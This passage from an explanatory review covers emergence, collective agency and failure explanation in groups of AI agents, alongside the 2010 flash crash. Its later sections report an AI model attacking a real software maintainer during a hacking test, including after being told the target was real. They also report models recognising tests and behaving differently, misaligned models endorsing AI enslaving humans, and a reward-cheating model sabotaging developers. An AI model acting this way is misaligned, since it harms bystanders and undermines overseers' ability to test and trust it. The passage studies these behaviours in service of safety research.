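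Rosas and colleagues also proved that a system has some emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future. A researcher can therefore test for emergence without guessing the feature first. If there is a candidate feature *V*, such as a group's total output, a simpler score is

Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − [*I*(*X*₁,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)]

The score is the information a feature's current state gives about its own future, minus the sum of the information each of the *n* parts gives separately about that future. A positive score is enough to establish emergence in this sense, but a negative one is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information once for every part that has it.

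Suppose ten agents all hold the same unchanging bit, and each also holds a private bit that changes at random, while the parity of the ten private bits stays fixed. If *V* consists of the shared bit and the parity, it carries 2 bits about its own future. Each agent provides 1 bit, so Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is entirely synergistic. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct this by adding back what the sum overcounted. Here the shared bit was counted nine extra times, so the first correction adds 9 and gives the right answer of 1. If smaller subsets of agents also share information, further corrections are necessary, and the computation they require rises steeply with the size of the group. Sas and colleagues used the corrected scores to detect emergence in simulated and real flocks.

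A full decomposition is feasible only for very small groups. It has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and over 7.8 million for six. Researchers who study larger groups usually examine pairs or triplets and combine the results.

Measuring emergence takes a lot of data, even for two agents. If each agent's behaviour has two levels, there are 16 combinations of what the two agents do now and what they do next. With three levels there are 81, but a game of 15 rounds has only 14 transitions. Small samples also inflate estimates of information, because two unrelated agents will seem slightly related by chance. Researchers therefore compare the score with a null distribution, the scores they get after shuffling the data to destroy the coordination. If the shuffle also destroys something other than coordination, such as a steady trend in everyone's behaviour, researchers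 can mistake that trend for emergence.

### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these tests to groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know the size of the group or what the others had guessed.

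Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 273 and all ten agents guess 27, the total is 270, which is too low. If they all move to 28, the total is 280, which is too high. To win, some agents have to guess higher than others, but they cannot discuss which ones.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

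The Ψ test, with the group's error as the feature, gave mixed results. Only about 3.5% of groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But combining the *p*-values from all the groups gave a highly significant result, and the typical score was above zero for all three prompts after a correction for bias. The evidence for emergence therefore depends on pooling many groups, and the test could rarely identify it in a single group.

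The test for synergy in pairs gave stronger results. It was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. But Riedl's robustness checks show how much depends on the null comparison. This table gives *p*-values for synergy in pairs when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two:

| What Riedl removed from the data first | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
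|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated agents that only follow the feedback | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The first comparison finds synergy with the first two prompts, while the second finds it only with the third. Riedl prefers the second comparison because it excludes agents that merely react to the same feedback. That is a good reason, but a *p*-value of 0.025 is weak evidence of synergy. If there were none, at least one of three such tests would have a *p*-value that low about 7% of the time.

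The third prompt had a clearer effect on alignment. The current guesses of three agents carried information about the group's next error only with this prompt (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so this information was mostly redundant. Lasting differences between agents appeared in more groups when agents had personas, and in still more with the third prompt. Since Riedl chose the prompts, these differences between conditions show that prompts can steer how a group coordinates. They are weaker evidence of spontaneous coordination, because Riedl told agents in the third prompt to complement one another.

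None of this changed the success rate significantly. But Riedl found that groups with both high synergy and high redundancy in the first ten rounds were more likely to win (*p* = 0.014), though neither alone predicted success. Using only early rounds was sensible, since groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop any pattern. The evidence that the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

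Four other models gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents won at most 14% of games with any prompt, but the pooled test still found synergy in pairs, so a group can have synergy and still do badly at its task. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All the results come from a single game.

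### When a group can be modelled as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts its behaviour. The prediction must also hold when someone intervenes, for example by changing the rewards.

Their formal condition compares a detailed model *M*, which contains every agent, with a simpler model *M*\*, which may treat the group as one. A translation *τ* turns outcomes in *M* into outcomes in *M*\*, and a second translation *ω* does the same for interventions. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that *ω* covers,

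*P*(*τ*(outcome in *M*) after *y*) = *P*(outcome in *M*\* after *ω*(*y*))

If the agents could settle on several outcomes, both models must allow the same set. The group is then a collective agent if the decision-maker in *M*\* always chooses what best serves some goal. Any behaviour serves a goal that rates every outcome equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances.

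They apply this to actor-critic systems, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic aims to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction, so neither aims at the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B does so 80% of the time. The good state pays a reward with probability 0.9, and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts

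A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

so the actor picks B. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions swap too, and the actor picks A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent whose goal is the reward. An existing method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither component has a reason to influence the state. The pair as a whole does have one, and someone who checked only the components' goals would miss it. The proof assumes a perfectly accurate critic, which real critics are not.

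Sharing a goal does not guarantee collective agency. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the same payoff:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. They form a collective agent if each assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt. Whether a group counts as one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about each other, even if their goals are identical.

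Real groups will rarely fit exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the single-agent description fits. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. The baseline was to predict no change:

| Voting method | Prediction error | Baseline error |
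|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences and the country maximises the total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly drawn citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two kinds of country behave much like single agents, but the third does not. Some of the error for the third kind is unavoidable because no model could predict which citizen the draw would select.

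Jørgensen and colleagues can also rule out collective agency in some cases. If the members' policies would stay the same whatever else changed, and the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends, the group is at most a trivial agent. They suggest using results like this to check that AI systems set to debate each other are not colluding, but they did not test any language models. Their framework describes only the strategies agents settle on, so it would not cover agents whose strategies keep cycling.

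### What the measures can miss

Both approaches depend on choices that the mathematics does not determine. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not specify the parts, the target or the timescale. For example, the exclusive-or has no synergy if an analyst treats the two bits as one part. Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, argues more generally that no universal method exists for finding the right system-level variables. Jørgensen and colleagues had to assume a formula for each country's goal, so a poor fit might mean only that they chose the wrong formula.

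Both approaches are harder with larger groups. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 1,000 agents form 499,500, and examining every pair would still miss a pattern like the parity of three bits. Testing for collective agency requires many interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues could simulate 1,000 interventions to train their model of the countries because each simulated citizen was a short formula. With AI agents, each intervention would require running the whole group again.

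A low synergy score is also poor evidence that a group is safe. Riedl and Rosas call behaviour emergent only if it involves synergy, and identical agents provide only redundant information. The nine Haiku agents always made the same choice, so their choices had no uncertainty and every information measure would be zero, even though their crowding made jobs fail. Anyone using synergy to monitor AI agents would need a separate check for herding.

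A high synergy score does not show that the group is doing harm. Agents dividing a sum could have the same synergy as agents dividing a market. A model of the group as one agent is more informative because it includes a goal, but the analyst has to propose that goal before testing it.

A high score also does not reveal the cause. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in a group's behaviour does not prove that the underlying mechanism involves many agents acting jointly, and they recommend experiments to find out. Such an experiment can be simple. In the study of agents with a shared store, researchers added one sentence to the instructions, telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Agents took a second look at the store only when that sentence was included.

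## Explaining a behaviour after it has been observed

People who have seen a system do something unexpected may have any of four goals. The first is to reproduce the behaviour under conditions they control. The second is to identify the agent or step that caused it, which AI researchers call failure attribution when the behaviour is a failure. The third is to describe the mechanism, the chain of influences that produces the behaviour. The fourth is to forecast when it will recur.

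People can measure or predict a behaviour without knowing its mechanism, and knowing the mechanism may not let them identify what set off a particular instance. Mogul's team measured Ethernet's unfairness without finding its mechanism, and commuters forecast rush-hour jams without knowing how they form. The known mechanism of phantom jams implies that a given jam may have no single driver to blame, because almost any driver's small slowdown could have started it.

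### Dennett's two black boxes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) about scientists who have a complete low-level record and still cannot explain an obvious regularity. In the version that Damper retells, a wire connects two boxes. One button on box A lights a red lamp on box B, and the other lights a green lamp. The scientists record the string of 0s and 1s sent along the wire, but it is different each time, and they cannot find what the strings that light the red lamp have in common. Some of them are tempted to call the behaviour emergent, because it seems unpredictable in principle from the strings.

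Box A contains a store of facts in English. Pressing the first button makes it pick a true statement at random, encode it and send it to box B. Pressing the second makes it send a false one. Box B checks each statement against its own store, which holds nearly the same facts in different words and a different code. It lights the red lamp for a true statement and the green lamp for a false one.

Even before they learn the secret, the scientists can reproduce the behaviour whenever they like and correctly predict which colour each button will cause. With patience, they could also trace one string through the circuits of box B and see why it lit the red lamp. But doing this for a million strings would not tell them why the first button always lights the red lamp, because truth is not a pattern in the digits. Dennett concludes that "there is no substitute for the intentional stance", his term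 for explaining a system by treating it as having beliefs and purposes. Damper concludes more broadly that an explanation has to use the right level of description.

Someone who knows the secret can also predict the effect of messages that box A has never sent. If they encode a true statement and put it on the wire themselves, they can expect the red lamp to light. Predicting such cases is a good test of whether an explanation is at the right level. However, somebody built the boxes around the idea of truth, so a simple explanation had to exist. A market or a group of AI agents may not have one.

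### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already falling because of worries about Greek government debt, collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At about 2:47 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close. It finished the day down 3.2%. Exchanges keep a record of every order, so investigators had far better data than most people who study complex systems.

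The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* almost five months later. Their account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index:

1. By 2:30, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
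2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
3. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs usually hold contracts only briefly, bought many of these contracts at first. From about 2:41 they sold aggressively to reduce their holdings.
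4. With few other buyers about, they then mostly traded with one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
5. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.
6. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

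The program's sales target created a feedback loop. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then start passing contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the program tries to sell 4,500, even though no more people want to own them. On 6 May the program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many, using methods that, unlike this program, took account of price and time.

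The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply. When they did, some sell orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices nobody expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

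Economists who later studied the same market agreed with parts of this account and disputed others. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these 16 followed the same trading pattern during the price collapse as on the previous three days. The crash is therefore a case of a system changing its behaviour while an important group of its components did not. These traders had never been willing to hold more than a few thousand contracts for long, which did not matter on an ordinary day.

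In "The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets", Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on a different connection, between the E-mini and a fund that holds the same shares. Traders normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this trading broke down shortly before the steepest fall, and that the breakdown cut E-mini sellers off from buyers in the fund's market.

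In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, his program had kept large sell orders slightly above the market price for more than two hours, moving them whenever the price changed, so that they would rarely trade. According to the government, these orders made up between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. The official report had not mentioned him. Hardly any of his sell orders led to trades, so someone studying completed trades would not have noticed them.

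Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash. He had switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded from detailed order data that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They judged the official explanation, one badly executed sale in a nervous market, to be consistent with the data.

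Even the role of that sale is debatable. By the regulators' own figures, the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when prices hit bottom. It sold the other 40,000 as prices recovered, so selling at that pace did not always push prices down. Defenders of the official account can reply that the market had hardly any buyers during the first 35,000 sales and more buyers during the rest.

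More detailed records might not settle this, because the dispute is largely about whether prices would have collapsed if Sarao had not traded that day, or if the mutual fund company had spread its sale over five hours. The records contain only what did happen, and nobody can rerun that afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which a large sale can cause a crash without any spoofing, but this shows only that spoofing was unnecessary in a market like their model. The question may also have no single answer. If the crash required both a thin market and a large sale, each was a cause, and neither can be singled out as the cause, just as neither the length nor the width of a field alone determines its area.

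The mechanism is better established than the attribution. Most of these accounts include a market short of buyers and programs that reacted to one another faster than people could step in. Understanding this mechanism supports only coarse forecasts. Someone can say that a large sale paced only by trading volume is dangerous in a thin market, but not on which day prices will collapse. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that their measure of one-sided trading, called VPIN, gave warning hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) calculated that VPIN peaked only after the crash and was a poor predictor of volatility in general, which Easley and colleagues disputed.

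In October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose and fell back within about 12 minutes with no obvious news to explain it. Five US agencies studied the trading records and found no single cause.

### Finding the agent and the step that failed

Teams of AI agents also leave a complete record, since developers can log every message and action. When a team fails, someone still has to read the log and work out what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents trying to answer difficult questions, often by searching the web.

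They define a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* of a run *τ* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*^(*i*,*t*)) = 0

where *τ*^(*i*,*t*) is the same run with that action corrected and everything after it adjusted to fit. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

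Three experts labelled the logs by reading them, which took a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the teams to see whether correcting the mistake would have prevented the failure, so an accuracy score on this dataset measures agreement with the experts' considered opinion.

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. It was best at identifying the agent when shown the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy, and best at finding the step when shown the log one step at a time, with only 14.2% accuracy. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

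Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on part of the same dataset. The table gives percentages, and its last row takes the best model in each column. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29:

| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
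|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54 | 13 | 55 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35 | 26 | 34 | 7 |
| Best 2026 result | 67 | 52 | 82 | 39 |

Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent in both short and long logs. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step in short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best at finding it in long ones. The figures for long logs are rough because they all correspond to whole numbers out of 28. The 39% means 11 correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

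Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of seven small open models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to identify the failing step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right on 13%. They conclude that the models hold information about the failure that their answers do not include. Part of the difference may arise because the probe was trained on labelled examples and could have learned where in a log failures tend to occur. *StepFinder* (2026), another attribution method, deliberately uses a step's position as one of its inputs.

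Weak attribution methods can still be useful when their results are combined across many failures. Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual failures, but all of them correctly identified which agent in one well-known team made the most decisive mistakes. That may be all a developer needs to know to decide which agent to improve first.

The larger problem is that some failures have no decisive mistake. When the four driverless cars wait for one another at the crossroads, each follows its rule, so there is no wrong action to correct. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines attribution as naming one agent and one step, but says researchers can extend the definition to chains of interacting causes. This would make the labels harder to agree on, and the experts already had doubts about many of the simpler ones.

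### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

Investigators of AI agents can restart the agents, which gives them a great advantage over investigators of a market. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, did this after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

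One possible explanation was that the model did not know the maintainer was real and would have stopped if it had. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model knew. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The investigators produced such a summary from just before the attack and added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated replies from the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

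With about four added facts, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model continued only because it lacked information. Nobody could have obtained this result by reading the original log.

The method isolates causes less precisely than changing one fact at a time would. The investigators added facts in random combinations and averaged the results, so they learned more about how behaviour varied with the amount of evidence than about which facts mattered. Some models also detected that the replays were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were fake.

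That problem is worse for comparisons between models. Anthropic's later models attacked less often in the Institute's simulations, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. The investigators could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising a test. They suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks is the underlying cause, but they did not have the details of that training. Much of their evidence also comes from the models' written reasoning, and they could not check whether it reflected what drove the behaviour.

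The replays also do not show how often the original behaviour would recur. The best evidence for that is a simple count. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the Institute's 43 runs. This rate of about 21% applies only to that test with those settings, so finding the rate for another task requires a new count.

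### Emergent misalignment

One example shows how much researchers can explain when they can both rerun a system and look inside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending dangerous activities to a bored user or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the further-trained model gave such answers about 6% of the time.

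"Emergent" has the looser sense here that it has in research on model size, since only one model is involved. Betley and colleagues came across the behaviour while studying something else. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, which the researchers rated as highly surprising.

The experiment's controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it seemed to matter.

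In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later found evidence for this inside a model. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, became more active after the bad training and responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original model produced harmful answers, and turning it down in the misaligned model reduced them, so the feature is a cause of the behaviour.

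A similar result holds for other models. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who removed such misbehaviour by subtracting a single direction from a model's internal activity. A direction taken from a model with one kind of bad training also worked on models with other kinds.

This explanation has had practical uses. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from normal ones by the feature's activity. In some cases this worked even when the share of bad training data was too small for their behavioural tests to reveal a problem. They also found that a few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore normal behaviour. In another study from 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing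 to sabotage its developers' work. If the harm comes from what the cheating implies about the model, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable should reduce it. When they tried this, the model kept cheating, but the broader misconduct fell by at least 75%.

Results like these count against Dyson's claim that explanations of emergent behaviour are illusory, since an illusory explanation would be unlikely to lead to a remedy that worked. But finding the toxic persona feature shows only what produces the behaviour inside the model, not why training strengthened a general trait when the narrow habit of writing flawed code would have fitted the examples just as well. It also does not explain why the misaligned model gave normal answers to the same eight questions about 80% of the time.

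Forecasting has improved least. Developers now know to worry about training data that makes the assistant look malicious, but they cannot list in advance every trait that a set of examples might imply. Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and in one case named the telegraph as a recent invention. The persona explanation accounts for this behaviour after it has been observed, but it is much less clear that anyone would have thought to test for it.

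### How far full explanation has got

For years, some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, aimed to describe a model's whole mechanism. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has largely turned away from that aim, which has proved hard to achieve. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of particular incidents. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, but the results are not yet dependable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

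The two teams' change of priorities is evidence that full explanation is difficult and slow, but they may also have changed because incidents were becoming more urgent. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the neurons (basic units) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Its best evidence comes from an early image model whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

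If Cammarata is right, researchers will have a much better description of the parts, just as Dennett's scientists had an excellent description of every string on the wire. But someone who knew what each neuron responded to would still have to work out which combinations of neurons produce a broad trait such as malice, and under what circumstances.

Lee and colleagues complain that research on groups of models mostly documents failures without explaining why they arise, and they propose tracing how harmful content passes from the internal activity of one model to that of another. This might work well for failures that consist of copying, but others may be more usefully described at a higher level than internal activity. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for most of the safety gap in the sepsis task from transcripts alone.

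## What this means for testing, monitoring and regulating AI systems

People who oversee AI systems usually have to act before anyone can explain what a system has done, and often before it has done anything. Two general arguments that they are bound to fail establish less than their short versions suggest. The first is that nobody can predict a system smarter than they are, and the second is that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls.

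### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict all the system's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

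The proof assumes that the person has no help. Someone who runs an exact copy of the system on the same inputs can see what it will decide, regardless of their own intelligence. The proof also rules out only complete prediction. A weak chess player cannot predict every move of a strong program, because then they could play equally well, but they can predict the next move when only one is legal.

Yampolskiy accepts that much else remains predictable. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they expected it to play to win. People can also be confident about some limits. Yampolskiy cites the argument that even a very smart system could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Designers can add other limits. If separate software rejects illegal moves, a chess program cannot make one, however capable it is. People can also measure frequencies,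 such as how often Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, though these are less useful if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it.

Guaranteeing that a system stays within a limit does not require predicting each step it takes, so Yampolskiy's proof does not support his conclusion that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible. A better reason for pessimism is that developers can rarely state and enforce every limit needed for a system that acts in the open world.

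Yampolskiy's argument also has little to do with groups. He suggests that surprise grows roughly in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. But the routers that synchronised their messages surprised the engineers who ran them despite having no intelligence, so keeping every AI agent below human level would not prevent that kind of surprise.

### Ashby's law

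The second argument comes from W. Ross Ashby, who set out the "law of requisite variety" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose that *D* different disturbances can hit a system and that a regulator has *R* different responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then the number of different outcomes, *O*, that the regulator has to put up with satisfies

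*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

Here is a case with eight disturbances and two responses, in which the letters stand for outcomes:

| Disturbance | Outcome under response 1 | Outcome under response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

A regulator who wants as few outcomes as possible can use response 1 for the odd-numbered disturbances and response 2 for the even-numbered ones. The outcomes are then a, a, c, c, e, e, g and g. That is four different outcomes, or eight disturbances divided by two responses. No strategy can produce fewer, because each letter appears only once in each column, so at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome. If only outcome a is acceptable, the regulator needs eight responses.

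The assumption about different outcomes does not hold if the regulator can switch the system off and the outcome is "off" whatever the disturbance was. That single response deals with all eight disturbances, although everyone loses the system's benefits.

Dyson's wording, which demands equal complexity, is much stronger than Ashby's. A thermostat has only two responses, heating on or off, yet it keeps a house comfortable even though the house has vastly more possible states. Most of those states don't affect the temperature. The thermostat can also respond again every few minutes, and three responses in a row allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different sequences. People who oversee AI agents therefore need enough responses for the disturbances that matter, and enough speed to use them, but they don't have to be as complex as the agents. An authority that can only approve or ban a model has too few responses,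 and one that meets once a month is too slow for most software failures.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for a charity called the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest attempt to list what could go wrong between AI systems. It describes three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the driverless cars that wait for one another at a crossroads. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the social dilemmas that Willis and colleagues simulated. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

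The report also lists seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they misunderstand or deceive one another |
| Network effects | A small change in who is connected to whom changes what the whole group does |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices, favour agents that behave badly |
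| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and produce feedback loops or chaos |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents, or attack with many agents at once |

Hammond and colleagues say that the factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They recommend evaluations of how agents behave together, technical work on mitigation (such as secure ways for agents to deal with one another), and collaboration with other fields, including law and financial regulation. Much of this is a research programme rather than rules that a government could adopt tomorrow. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, a short summary from February 2025, that most of the dynamics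 had not yet appeared. Experimenters have since produced several of them in groups of language models, so the list looks less speculative, but it still does not show which risks are the most likely.

### Testing whole groups

Developers can test agents together as well as one at a time. This is the most direct answer to the problem of composition, and it has the best experimental support of any measure here. Srinivasan and colleagues needed group tests to measure the safety gap between teams and single agents, and those tests also showed which remedies worked on which task. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) also argue, on conceptual grounds, that evaluators should examine how agents communicate as well as how one model answers one prompt.

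Testers can cover only a few of the possible groups of AI models. If 20 models are in common use, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and each group can be run with different instructions, tools and numbers of copies. The models also belong to different companies, and Hammond and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy may stop developers from testing their agents together. They suggest that government institutes could arrange such tests.

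Testing can also miss a harmful outcome because there are too few runs. If the outcome has probability *r* in each run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. Even 30 clean runs cannot completely rule out a failure that happens in a tenth of all runs. Using larger groups may not help much, because a thousand agents that influence one another may all follow the same early accident. The run then provides only one observation of the group's final state.

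### Simulation

When nobody knows a shortcut for predicting a group's behaviour, running a simulation may be the only way to find out what the group will do. Simulations are also easy to repeat, which makes them the natural way to study outcomes that depend on chance.

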